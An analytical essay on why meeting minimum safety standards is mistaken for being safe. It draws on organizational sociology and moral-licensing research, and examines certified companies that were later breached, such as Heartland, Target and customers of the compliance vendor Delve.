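# How Minimum Safety Standards Come to Be Treated as Sufficient, in Industry and in AI Labs

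## What it means to treat a minimum as enough

A minimum safety standard is a requirement that an organization, product or person must meet before an activity may go ahead. Building codes, surgical checklists, security rules for companies that handle payment cards, and the safety policies that AI companies publish all contain such requirements. The people who write them usually intend organizations to meet the standard and then keep looking for whatever else could go wrong. A common complaint after accidents is that managers took meeting the standard as their reason to proceed and never looked further.

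Treating a minimum as enough is the elementary error of mistaking a necessary condition for a sufficient one. The rule "if a plant misses the bar, it is unsafe" means that a plant must meet the bar to be safe, but it does not rule out a plant that meets the bar and is still unsafe. Similarly, a person needs a ticket to win the lottery, but having one does not guarantee a win.

Hardly anyone would say outright that a plant must be safe because it meets a minimum standard. The mistake is easier to make in practice because passing is evidence of safety. Suppose that 60 of 100 plants are safe and all 60 meet the standard, but 20 of the 40 unsafe plants meet it too. A plant picked at random has a 60% chance of being safe, while a plant picked from the 80 that passed has a 75% chance. A pass therefore makes it more likely that a plant is safe, but a quarter of the plants that pass are still unsafe.

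### Bars, certificates and permission slips

A minimum bar is a requirement that is necessary for safety but that nobody meant to be enough for it. The legal tread depth for tyres is an example, because bald tyres are dangerous in the rain, but a car with good tyres may still have a drunk driver. Certification is an assessor's statement that an organization met a written standard at a given time. A car can pass its yearly inspection, for instance, and have its brakes fail a week later. In an audit, someone compares records, and sometimes the work itself, with stated criteria. An accountant auditing a sports club may find a receipt for every payment and still not know whether the club spent its money sensibly. The accounting scholar Michael Power built a theory of auditing around this kind of gap.

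Reification means treating a simplified model or rule as if it were the thing it stands for. A hiker reifies a map by trusting the path it shows after the real path has slid into the river. People reify a safety standard when they take passing it to mean that something is safe.

A permission slip is a met requirement that someone uses as the reason to go ahead or to stop looking for danger. For example, a driver hears a new grinding noise on the morning of a long trip and sets off anyway because the car passed its inspection in March. Reification is a false belief, but someone can use a permission slip without believing anything false. The driver may know that the inspection proves little about the noise and still cite it to reassure a worried passenger. Not every permission slip is bad. No aircraft would take off if its crew had to search for hazards until none remained, and short rules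 have serious defenders, who argue that they can work better than fuller analysis when information is poor.

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what safeguards it then applies. It is similar to a mountaineering club choosing and writing down, before the season starts, the wind speed at which its guides will turn back, and then having those guides measure the wind.

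### Decoupling and Goodhart's law

Sociologists noticed long ago that what organizations do can come to differ from what they write down, without anyone in particular cheating. In the classic account, *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why formal departments, programs and procedures keep multiplying when so much research had found that daily work doesn't follow them. Their answer was that these formal parts give an organization legitimacy. Investors, courts and government agencies trust an organization that has them, whether or not they help with the work. For example, a "No Smoking" sign protects a building's owner from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it.

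The recognized parts of the formal structure often fit the work badly because general rules don't suit every particular task. An organization could refuse the rules or admit that it doesn't follow them, but either way it would lose the trust it wanted. Meyer and Rowan argued that it will more often decouple, which means keeping the formal structure, letting practice vary, and inspecting lightly, because close inspection would only put the mismatch on record. They thought outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees cooperate in this, since they tend to accept credentials at face value because doing so is more stable and certain than checking.

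Meyer and Rowan offered propositions and illustrations but no data of their own. Their theory is less cynical than its reputation. They took no position on whether decoupled organizations do worse overall, and they thought that people who commit themselves to the official picture often work hard behind the scenes to make things run. Later studies supplied some evidence. Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining institutional decoupling*, followed large US corporations that announced share buyback programs at a time when outsiders wanted proof that managers were under control. Some companies carried out the programs, while at others they stayed largely symbolic. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinationals. They found that where local units responded to outside pressure without central coordination, the gap between policy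 and practice was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned.

All of that concerns policy-practice decoupling, in which an organization has a rule and doesn't follow it. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued from a review of the research that a different gap has become more common and matters more. In what they called means-ends decoupling, the organization follows the rule, but the rule has little to do with the goal. A hospital whose staff ignore its hand-washing policy has the first problem, while a hospital where everybody washes their hands but infections come in through the catheters has the second. Bromley and Powell expected organizations with means-ends decoupling to grow more complicated inside, reform themselves perpetually and divert resources from their core goals as they try to monitor activities whose link to results is unclear.

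The means-ends gap is the more awkward one for minimum standards, because an inspector who checks compliance will find nothing wrong. Stricter enforcement may even widen the gap, because catching cheats requires concrete, uniform rules that an assessor can verify, and such rules will suit some sites poorly.

Goodhart's law explains how passing a standard can become weaker evidence of safety over time. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once authorities use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If 16 more of the unsafe plants in the earlier example of 100 learn what inspectors look at and arrange to pass without becoming safer, 96 plants pass, of which 60 are safe. The probability that a passing plant is safe falls from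 75% to 62.5%, barely above the 60% for a plant about which nothing is known. Passing is still as necessary for safety as before, but it now provides little evidence that a plant is safe.

### Why people might stop at the bar

Four mechanisms could plausibly lead an organization to stop at the minimum. They can operate together, but they leave different evidence. Identifying which one is at work matters because the remedies differ.

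People may swap a hard question for one they can check. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described this habit in individuals, who tend to report their current mood when asked how satisfied they are with their lives. Similarly, it is hard to determine whether a refinery is safe, but quick to check whether it has completed the required items. Meyer and Rowan described something close to an organizational version, in which categories replace results: "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." They added that such organizations tend to let data on actual performance disappear, which removes the evidence that could expose the swap. If this habit explains why a minimum is treated as enough, the people involved should be sincerely surprised by an accident, and better information about the hard question should help.

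Cost pressure can lead managers to treat a minimum as enough even when they don't confuse compliance with safety. Suppose a plant spends 100 on safety, of which the standard requires 70, and head office wants to cut the total by 20. Someone outside the plant will notice if a required item is cut, but probably nobody will notice cuts to the rest. So the whole cut comes out of the 30 above the requirement, removing two-thirds of it, and the plant's compliance record stays spotless. This would likely show up in budgets and staffing years before it led to an accident. Reminding managers of the difference between compliance and safety would do little, because they already know it.

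Meeting a standard also protects people from blame. Meyer and Rowan wrote that using accepted techniques "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence". Their example is econometric analyses that perhaps nobody reads or believes, but that managers can use after a plan fails to show that they followed prudent procedures. If staff meet a standard mainly to avoid blame, they will probably put more care into documenting compliance than into finding hazards. They may even have a reason not to look for hazards, since a written record of one would show that the organization knew about it.

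The remaining explanation is moral licensing, the idea that a good act makes a later lapse feel allowed. Managers who have just paid for a demanding certification might feel that their company has done its share, and be less strict about the next decision. The explanation is appealing, and people are quick to use it.

### The evidence for moral licensing

*Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) reports the original experiments, which were done with Princeton undergraduates. In the first study, one group judged five demeaning statements about "most" women, which are easy to reject, and another judged the same statements about "some" women, which are harder to reject. A third group saw no statements. All the students then imagined hiring a sales representative for a cement company and rated whether the job suited one gender better, on a seven-point scale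 where 4 was neutral and higher numbers favoured a man. The "most" group averaged 4.8, the "some" group 4.3, and the group that saw no statements 4.5. Only the men showed the effect, a gender difference that Monin and Miller had not predicted.

Their second study, with 132 students, is closer to the case of a safety standard. Students first chose among five applicants for a consulting job, one of whom was plainly the strongest. The strongest applicant was a white woman or a Black man for some students, and a white man for the others. Students who could pick the woman or the Black man later leaned further towards a man, or a white candidate, for a different job (4.8 against 4.4). Picking the strongest applicant was almost no evidence of good character, since anyone would have done it, but it still seemed to work as a credential. A third study, with just 30 students across three conditions,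 found the same effect when a different experimenter, unaware of the earlier choice, collected the later answer. Monin and Miller concluded that credentials reassure people about themselves as well as protecting their reputation.

Many studies of moral licensing followed. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) describes two meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies. One found an average effect of d = 0.31 over 91 studies and the other 0.32 over 106, where d is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. That would be a modest but real effect. But journals prefer positive results, so a pool of published studies overrepresents them. Kuper and Bott corrected for this bias using two methods. One gave d = 0.18 and the other −0.05, which is essentially no effect. They thought 0.18 might be too high and −0.05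 too low.

Direct replications have mostly failed. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated Monin and Miller's second study with 932 Americans online. They found an effect near zero in the ethnicity scenario and in the wrong direction in the gender scenario (d between −0.50 and −0.38). *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports failures to replicate a different classic experiment, in which people wrote about their own good traits and then decided how much to give to charity. The main exception is a replication of Monin and Miller's first study with 3,134 participants, which Kuper and Bott list as a success (d = 0.15). Researchers disputed even that result because the study did not reproduce the difference between men and women. *Be careful what you wish for* (2016), a reply from the original researchers' side, pointed out that the theory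 had predicted only the overall effect.

Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test, in *Moral Licensing*. They drew studies at random from the literature and re-ran them online with two and a half times the original number of participants, which gave 25 findings to compare. Licensing appeared in 73% of the originals but 8% of the replications. Another 20% of the replications showed the opposite, moral consistency, where one good act leads to more good acts, and the rest showed no effect. Consistency would help minimum standards, because an organization that met one would then be more inclined to do more.

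The one serious attempt to reconcile the licensing effect with its failed replications is *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025). It pooled 115 experiments and compared those in which someone was watching the participants with those in which nobody was. After correction for publication bias, the effect size (g, which reads much like d) was 0.51 with an observer and −0.01 without one. That could explain why anonymous online replications keep failing. It is also hard to reconcile with Monin and Miller's claim about self-image, which rested mainly on the study with 30 students. If licensing needs an audience, it has more to do with what people can get away with in front of others than with an inner moral balance, and it becomes hard to distinguish from protection against blame. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* describes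 two runs of an experiment that comes close to the case of a safety standard. Participants imagined managing a factory in an industry that had agreed to run its toxic-gas filters 60% of the time, and said how long they would run their own. Answers did not differ reliably between those who had first written about their good traits and those who had written with neutral words. The factory was imaginary, though, and each participant decided alone. Licensing is the most doubtful of the four mechanisms as an explanation for what a company does.

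### Two firms and a certificate

Even if firms stop at a minimum standard, the standard may not do harm. A small example illustrates the trade-off. A firm does s units of safety work, each costing 2. Its expected loss from accidents is 20 × 0.5^s, so the loss starts at 20 and halves with every unit. A careful firm knows this and picks the s that minimizes expected loss plus the cost of safety work. A careless firm does the same calculation but believes its risk is a quarter of the true one, so it uses 5 × 0.5^s as its expected loss.

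Any firm with s of at least 2 can now get a voluntary certificate. Courts and insurers treat a certified firm more leniently, so it bears only half of any loss and other people bear the rest. Customers also like the certificate, which brings in extra sales worth 1. The last four columns below give each firm's total cost as the firm sees it.

| Safety work s | True expected loss | Careful, no certificate | Careless, no certificate | Careful, with certificate on offer | Careless, with certificate on offer |
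|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 12 | **4.5** | 12 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 5.25 | **5.5** | **3.63** |
| 3 | 2.5 | **8.5** | 6.63 | 6.25 | 5.31 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 9.25 | 8.31 | 7.63 | 7.16 |

Without the certificate, the careful firm chooses 3 units, for a total of 2.5 + 6 = 8.5, and the careless firm chooses 1, for a total of 2.5 + 2 = 4.5. With the certificate, both choose 2. The careful firm's total is then 2.5 + 4 − 1 = 5.5, compared with 1.25 + 6 − 1 = 6.25 if it had stayed at 3. The careless firm's total is 0.625 + 4 − 1, or about 3.63. True expected loss doubles at the careful firm, from 2.5 to 5, and halves at the careless one, from 10 to 5. The certificate therefore lowers the average loss from 6.25 to 5, even though it leads the careful firm to do less.

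Neither firm here has mistaken the minimum standard for safety itself. The careful firm knows that 3 units are safer than 2, but drops the third because it is no longer profitable. Changing one part of the certificate at a time shows where the damage comes from.

| Arrangement | Careful firm's s | Careless firm's s | Average true loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 3 | 1 | 6.25 |
| Certificate at 2, with sales and halved loss | 2 | 2 | 5 |
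| Certificate at 2, with sales only | 3 | 2 | 3.75 |
| Certificate at 2, with halved loss only | 2 | 1 | 7.5 |
| Certificate at 3, with sales and halved loss | 3 | 1 | 6.25 |

The extra sales lead the careless firm to take more care, while the protection from loss leads the careful firm to take less. A certificate that brought only protection would be worse than no certificate. Raising the standard to 3 doesn't help, because the careless firm then ignores it.

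The result also depends on the share of careful firms in the industry. Introducing the certificate raises each careful firm's expected loss by 2.5 and lowers each careless firm's by 5, so the average loss falls only if fewer than two-thirds of the firms are careful. With nine careful firms for every careless one, the certificate raises the average loss from 3.25 to 5.

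## Companies certified as secure and then breached

Almost every business that takes payment cards has to meet a standard much like the voluntary one in that example. Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB wrote the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in 2004, merging their separate rules, and founded the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006 to maintain it. The standard applies to any company that stores, processes or transmits card data. Few governments require it, but the card brands put it in their contracts with banks, and the banks put it in theirs with merchants. A merchant that refuses to comply may lose the ability to take cards.

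PCI DSS has twelve main requirements. Companies must, for example, run firewalls, replace default passwords, encrypt card numbers sent over public networks, and keep logs. The requirements contain more than 200 detailed items, and a company must satisfy every one that applies to it. Small merchants mostly assess themselves with a questionnaire. At the largest merchants, such as those with over six million Visa transactions a year, an outside assessor usually interviews staff, inspects a sample of machines, and writes a report. The Council trains and approves the assessors, but each company chooses and pays its own. Researchers have since tested this arrangement in experiments with factory auditors.

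An assessor examines a company for perhaps a few weeks a year. If an engineer makes an unsafe change to the firewall for a new supplier just after the assessment, the company falls out of compliance but keeps its certificate. Quarterly external scans catch some changes like this, but not most of what could change. The assessment covers only the systems that handle card data and whatever connects to them, so a company can reduce the work by isolating the rest of its network, which the assessor then spends little time examining.

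### Heartland

Heartland Payment Systems passed card payments between banks and some 250,000 American businesses. In *Heartland Payment Systems*, a case study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Cheney (2010) traced a breach of the company to a form on one of its web pages. The code behind the form was about eight years old, and neither audits nor monitoring had flagged its flaw. In late 2007 attackers typed database commands into the form and got into the corporate network, which did not process payments. They then spent almost six months working their way into the payment processing network.

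Heartland got its clean assessment in the middle of those six months. *Three processors breached, all claim to have been compliant (update 1)*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2009), reproduces a statement by Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr. He said that the company had been certified for five years running, most recently in April 2008, and that nothing significant had changed between then and May, when the intrusion into the payment system began. Carr meant this as a defense of the company, but it reflects poorly on the certificate, because by Cheney's dates the intruders had already been in the corporate network for about four months when the assessor signed off.

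Once inside Heartland's payment network, the attackers installed a program that copied card data as it passed through. The data was unencrypted at that point, which the standard allowed because it required encryption only on open, public networks. Visa and Mastercard warned Heartland about suspicious transactions in the autumn, and the company found the program in January 2009. US prosecutors said more than 130 million card numbers were stolen from Heartland and a few other companies. The breach cost Heartland roughly $140 million.

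Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant companies in March 2009 and said Heartland had not been compliant at the time of the breach, but did not publish what the company had got wrong. Dissent noted that two other breached processors, RBS WorldPay and Symmetrex, also said they had been compliant. Carr later told the magazine *CSO* that his assessors' audits had been "of no value whatsoever", and complained that the assessors had told Heartland it was secure.

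Heartland's assessor was Trustwave, a Chicago security firm. In 2018 two insurers that had paid out on the breach sued Trustwave for $30 million, alleging that Visa's review had found basic violations Trustwave should have caught, such as inadequate firewalls and unchanged default passwords. Trustwave denied wrongdoing. If the insurers were right, the certificate was wrong when Trustwave issued it, and Heartland is a poor example of people reading too much into a sound certificate.

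### Target

The American retailer Target passed its security assessment in September 2013. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (US Senate Commerce Committee staff, 2014) reconstructs the next three months from public reports. Attackers stole a login from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor that used it for billing and project paperwork. They used it to enter Target's network on November 12, less than two months after the assessment. Over the following two weeks they tested their software on a few cash registers, and by November 30 they had installed it on most of Target's registers. The software copied card details from a register's memory just before they were encrypted.

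Target had recently bought a $1.6 million detection system from the security company FireEye. Riley, Elgin and colleagues (2014) reported in *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers* that the system raised an alarm on November 30. Target's monitoring team in Bangalore passed the alarm to headquarters in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. More alarms followed on December 2, the day stolen data began to leave. The system could also delete malicious software automatically, but Target's staff had turned that feature off. Target removed the malicious software only after federal investigators contacted the company on December 12. By then the attackers had 40 million card numbers, as well as names and contact details for up to 70 million people. Target later put its costs at $292 million before insurance.

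The contractor's login should not have given access to the registers. Days after the breach became public, Target hired consultants from Verizon to test its network's security. The journalist Brian Krebs obtained their confidential report and described it in 2015, though Target would not say whether it was authentic. Once inside the network, the consultants found nothing to stop them from reaching a register, and they reached one through a deli scale in a different store. They also cracked 86% of about 547,000 passwords within a week. PCI DSS does not require a company to segment its network, but the assessment must cover any system that can reach card data. So the assessor either examined the separation between the contractor's systems and the registers and missed the gaps, or accepted Target's description of a separation that did not exist, but too little has been published to tell which.

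Neither case offers much evidence that anyone treated the certificate as a reason to do less about security. At Target, somebody ignored an alarm, but no account of the breach has that person citing the September assessment as the reason. The Heartland case offers more evidence, because Carr said the clean reports had misled the company. But he said so after the breach, when he had a strong motive to blame the assessor.

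Two banks sued Target and Trustwave in March 2014, claiming that Trustwave had also certified Target, but dropped the case within days. Trustwave's chief executive denied that Target had outsourced its data security to his firm or that the firm monitored Target's network. Affinity Gaming, a casino operator, hired Trustwave in 2013 to investigate a breach. In a 2015 suit, it alleged that Trustwave had declared the breach contained while the intruders still had access. Trustwave disputed that too. Three breached clients don't show that Trustwave's work was poor, because it was one of the largest firms in the business, and a firm with thousands of clients will have some that are breached even if its work is excellent.

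### "No compliant company has been breached"

The card industry responded that investigators had never found a breached company to be compliant at the time of its breach. Visa's chief risk officer, Ellen Richey, said this in March 2009, days after Visa delisted Heartland. Bob Russo, who ran the PCI Security Standards Council, told a congressional subcommittee much the same later that month. Verizon, which both assesses companies and investigates breaches, repeated the claim in its *2015 PCI Compliance Report*, saying it had found no exceptions in ten years of investigations.

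The answer is more plausible than it may sound, because companies do slip. When an assessor comes back for the yearly visit, the company usually has some faults to fix before it can get a clean final report. Verizon published the share of companies that had no faults at that stage:

| Year of assessment | Fully compliant before fixes |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 20.0% |
| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2017 | 52.5% |
| 2018 | 36.7% |
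| 2019 | 27.9% |
| 2020 | 43.4% |

In most of these years, more than half the companies had let at least one requirement lapse since their last certificate. The figures come from assessments by Verizon and, in later years, some partner firms, and they count a company that missed one item the same as one that missed fifty. Even so, it is quite likely that a company picked at random on a random day is out of compliance. A company can also be certified after a breach has begun. The supermarket chain Hannaford received its certificate in February 2008, one day after it learned of a breach that had been running for more than two months.

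In February 2009, Dissent asked the Council whether a company could ever count as compliant if its firewall had failed to protect card data, which was close to asking whether the industry's answer could ever turn out to be false. Dissent received an automatic reply in March saying that an answer would follow, but none had arrived by the end of the month.

At face value, the record looks like strong evidence for the standard. If compliance made no difference to breaches and 28% of companies were fully compliant at any given moment (Verizon's 2019 figure), the chance that ten breached companies would all be non-compliant would be 0.72^10, or about 4%. Verizon had investigated many more than ten, which makes the chance smaller still.

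That calculation wrongly assumes that investigators judge breached companies the way assessors judge other companies. An assessor looks at a sample of machines and lets the company fix its faults before the final report. An investigator knows that someone got in, follows the route they took, and needs only one failed item out of more than 200 to find the company non-compliant. The break-in itself usually points to one. If a search like that would find a fault in 99 of every 100 companies, breached or not, the chance that ten breached companies all fail is 0.99^10, or about 90%, so their failures would be no evidence that the standard works.

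It is also suspicious that a few hundred investigations found no company that was compliant when it was breached. Suppose compliance prevents nine breaches out of ten, which would be exceptionally good for a security standard. With 28% of companies compliant, about 4 of every 100 breached companies would still have been compliant at the time, so the investigations should have found several. Finding none suggests that the review after a breach nearly always finds some failure to comply, whatever state the company was in.

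The card brands also had a financial interest in findings of non-compliance. Under Visa's rules, a bank could avoid fines for a merchant's breach if the investigation showed that the merchant had been fully compliant at the time. A finding of non-compliance therefore let the card brands recover costs they would otherwise have had to absorb. Even if the investigators were honest, the card brands had little reason to argue that a breached company had met every requirement.

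Nobody seems to have run a fair test of the industry's answer. Such a test would send the same investigators, with the same amount of time, to a mix of breached and unbreached companies without telling them which were which. Finding 95% of the unbreached companies non-compliant would give the answer very little support, while finding 50% would support it strongly.

Even if the answer is right, it defends the standard by making the certificate less credible. A customer choosing a payment processor can check whether it holds a certificate, but not whether it would pass today. If certified companies so often fall out of compliance, the certificate is weak evidence of the compliance that is supposed to keep the data safe.

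### What a SOC 2 report covers

Companies that sell software to other businesses face a similar demand, but from their customers rather than a card brand. The customers ask for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* describes these reports, which date from 2011, as examinations by certified public accountants (CPAs) under standards set by the American Institute of CPAs. The accountant gives an opinion on whether a company's controls over customer data are suitably designed and operate effectively. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests how the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

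PCI DSS gives every company the same list of requirements, but in a SOC 2 examination the company decides which systems to include and writes its own controls to meet general criteria. The accountant tests those controls, so two companies with clean reports may have promised quite different things. "SOC 2 compliant" is a marketing phrase, and according to the Journal of Accountancy, examiners never use the word "compliance." They write the reports for readers who know the system well enough to judge what the tests covered. A badge on a website omits the systems, controls and tests, so people can easily assume that even an honest SOC 2 report covers more than it does.

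Many companies want a SOC 2 report only because a contract requires one, and a market has grown to supply reports quickly. Journal of Accountancy counted dozens of software vendors, some of them promising results within weeks or hours. Most of the vendors can't sign reports themselves, so they send clients to accounting firms in their networks. The vendors argue that their tools make SOC 2 cheaper and more accessible, and accountants concede that collecting evidence automatically is better than relying on a folder of screenshots. But the accountants complained of pressure to cut corners. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said that some firms' reports were identical apart from the client's logo. The article appeared in February 2026, a month before the accusations against one vendor, Delve, became public.

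### The accusations against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of MIT in 2023 to found Delve, which sold software for getting through SOC 2 and similar examinations. Y Combinator backed the company, and The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) puts its valuation at $300 million. Sherry reported in *Inc.* that an anonymous author published a long attack on the company on March 18, 2026. The author, DeepDelver, claimed in *Delve* (2026) to work for one of the company's customers and to have compared notes with several others.

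According to DeepDelver, the salespeople said SOC 2 would take the customer 10 hours of work instead of the hundreds it once took. Their best offer started at $15,000, came down to $13,000 on the call, and fell to $6,000 when the customer mentioned a competitor. Delve then added a second certification (ISO 27001) and a 200-hour penetration test, in which hired testers try to break in. The customer had 24 hours to sign. This comes from one anonymous account, but little of it would be improper even if true, because companies negotiate prices and a buyer who wants only the document will sensibly look for the cheapest one.

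The allegations about the product are far more serious. DeepDelver says that Delve's software came filled in with evidence of things that had never happened, including board meeting minutes, which customers could accept with a click. It says that a public "trust page" listing the customer's security measures was ready before the customer had done any work, and that more than half of those measures were never put in place. Most seriously, it alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance, and that audit firms signed them without checking.

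DeepDelver also admits that their own company adopted the ready-made policies knowing that they described security the company did not have, and that clients and investors would read them. Nobody had time to rewrite them. This admission is more useful here than most of the accusations because it goes against DeepDelver's own interest. The staff doubted that such work could pass an audit, but Delve told them that no customer had ever failed one, and they "just wanted to get the job done quickly and move on". They needed a document to close deals, and they stopped working on it once it was good enough for that purpose.

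Delve denied the charges. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve said that it issues no compliance reports and only helps customers prepare for them. It later added that it does not fake evidence and that independent licensed firms issue the reports. It called the accusations a mix of "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context" and said that every vendor uses policy templates. It also offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. Kaushik conceded that Delve "grew too fast and fell short", according to Observatorio Global UDLAP. The company removed some audit firms from its network, and Y Combinator cut ties with Delve.

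Delve's denial and the accusation could both be partly true. An independent auditor may well have signed every report, as Delve says, even if someone else wrote the text. Shared templates alone are weak evidence for the accusation, because two small software companies might reasonably adopt the same password policy. Identical audit tests and conclusions would be much harder to explain, since they are meant to record what an accountant found at one company.

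The accounting profession has since adopted nearly that distinction. The AICPA runs peer reviews, in which accountants check each other's firms. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes guidance from May 2026 on firms that produce reports with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Such work counts as "nonconforming", meaning it breaks professional standards in important respects. Where the timelines look unreasonable, the guidance suggests comparing about five of a firm's reports. Reviewers could previously look at just one, and a copied report can look fine on its own.

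No court, regulator or accounting body is publicly known to have ruled on the allegations against Delve by early December 2026. The AICPA says on its ethics page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor, and that it will act against members if auditors broke the rules. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the AICPA also opened a consultation in October on changing the SOC 2 criteria themselves. Plaintiffs in a Texas class action filed in April allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 reports. ComplianceHub.Wiki, which summarized the complaint, stressed that the claims were unproven.

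### LiteLLM and Context AI

Six days after DeepDelver's article, attackers hit one of Delve's customers, the company behind LiteLLM. LiteLLM is a free software library that lets programmers reach more than 100 AI models through one interface, and users download it millions of times a day. The company advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification, and Delve had handled the certification work.

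According to TechInformed, attackers used stolen credentials on March 19 to publish malicious versions of Trivy, a security scanner made by another company. LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically when building each release, without specifying a version, so its build system downloaded a malicious one. That system also held long-lived passwords for publishing releases. On March 24, the attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that searched users' machines for passwords and cloud keys and sent them to the attackers. A bug in the malicious code crashed a user's computer, which exposed the attack, and the site that distributes the library quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes.

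Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor, a $10 billion company that supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a breach linked to the attack. Mercor had not been a Delve customer itself. The plaintiffs in Texas sued Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM's maker together, alleging that LiteLLM had used Delve's certificates to assure companies like Mercor that its controls were sound.

Even if every allegation about Delve is true, an honest accountant might also have missed the problem, so the timing doesn't show that a fake certificate let the attackers in. A thorough examination could have questioned the shared build system and the stored passwords. But SOC 2 has no fixed requirement that a company choose which version of its scanner it runs, and the attackers got in through a security tool, which auditors normally like to see. LiteLLM dropped Delve, hired the rival vendor Vanta and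 said it would find independent auditors. It has since announced a new report in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. The plaintiffs treat the switch as a tacit admission that the old certificates were inadequate, but almost any company would have switched that week, whatever it thought of its certificates.

A second case followed in April. Someone at the web-hosting company Vercel had installed an app from Context AI, a start-up that trains AI agents, and connected it to a company Google account. Hackers used the connection to reach some of Vercel's internal systems and customer data. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* confirmed that Delve had handled Context AI's certification. Like LiteLLM, Context AI moved to Vanta and a new auditor.

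The same article mentions a third company, Lovable, which makes software for building apps with AI. Lovable said it had left Delve in late 2025, and it had already redone one of its certifications elsewhere. But it also admitted that it had accidentally exposed customers' chat data to the public and had dismissed warnings about the problem months earlier. This is closer to what happened at Target than to anything DeepDelver alleged, because the company was warned and did not act, which can happen even when a certificate is genuine.

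Someone who read too much into a genuine certificate can correct the mistake by reading the report and asking what it left out. If the certificate was false, careful reading would not have helped, because the tests it described never took place. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warned that if certifications turn out to be flawed, the companies that relied on them, in this case Delve's customers, may be liable.

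### What a list of victims leaves out

Heartland, Hannaford, Target, LiteLLM and Context AI had all been certified as secure before they were breached. A list of such companies, however long, can't show that certification doesn't work.

Suppose 1,000 companies are certified as secure and 1,000 similar ones are not. In one year, attackers breach 20 of the certified companies and 60 of the others. The certified companies' risk is 2%, a third of the 6% risk for the others. A journalist could still write 20 alarming and accurate stories about certified companies that lost their customers' data.

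Most breached companies can be certified even when certified companies are much safer. If attackers breach 2% of 3,000 certified companies and 6% of 500 uncertified ones, they breach 60 certified companies and 30 uncertified ones, so two-thirds of the victims were certified. Payment cards are an extreme case, because the card brands require nearly every large processor and retailer to pass an assessment, so nearly every large victim will have passed one.

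The comparison between 20 and 60 doesn't prove that certificates work, either. Companies that seek a certificate may be more careful to begin with. Imagine that the certificate does nothing at all, and that attackers breach 1% of careful companies and 11% of careless ones. The numbers could come out like this:

| | Careful companies | Careless companies | Breaches among careful | Breaches among careless | Total breaches |
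|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 900 | 100 | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Uncertified | 500 | 500 | 5 | 55 | 60 |

The totals are still 20 and 60, but here getting certified doesn't protect a company. A customer would still do well to choose a certified supplier, because certified companies tend to be more careful, but a regulator who required certification would prevent no breaches. The opposite bias is also possible. Certified companies may hold more card data and attract more skilled attackers, which could make a useful certificate look useless.

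A few studies have compared the two groups, but none well enough to settle the matter. For its first report on PCI DSS, in 2010, Verizon compared companies whose breaches it had investigated with companies it had assessed routinely. The breached companies were 50% less likely to be compliant. The comparison group makes this better evidence than the claim that no compliant company has ever been breached. But Verizon judged one group after a breach and the other before any, so the comparison has the same problem with hindsight.

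The Ponemon Institute surveyed several hundred security staff in 2011 for Imperva, a company that sells security products. According to the respondents, 36% of the companies that complied with PCI DSS had a breach of card data in the previous two years, compared with 62% of the others. The respondents also reported their own companies' compliance, and a company that monitors its network poorly may not know about a breach. This would make the non-compliant companies look better than they are, so the true gap could be wider.

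The British government says that organizations with the five basic technical controls covered by its Cyber Essentials certificate make 92% fewer insurance claims. Careful organizations are more likely to sign up, which could explain some of the difference, but a difference that large would be surprising if the controls did nothing.

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more likely to be untrustworthy than sites without one. Using independent tests for spam and malicious downloads, Edelman judged 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. He attributed the difference to TRUSTe's lax standards and to the fact that sites with something to hide had the most to gain from a seal. The Federal Trade Commission later charged that TRUSTe had skipped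 more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised, and TRUSTe settled the case in 2014.

Whether certified companies are safer or less safe than uncertified ones therefore seems to depend on how hard the certificate is to get. A certificate that takes real work will probably go to safer companies, whether or not the work made them safer. One that is cheap and easy to get, but that customers still trust, will appeal most to companies that could not earn that trust otherwise. This is why the price and speed of SOC 2 reports matter even if every allegation against Delve is false.

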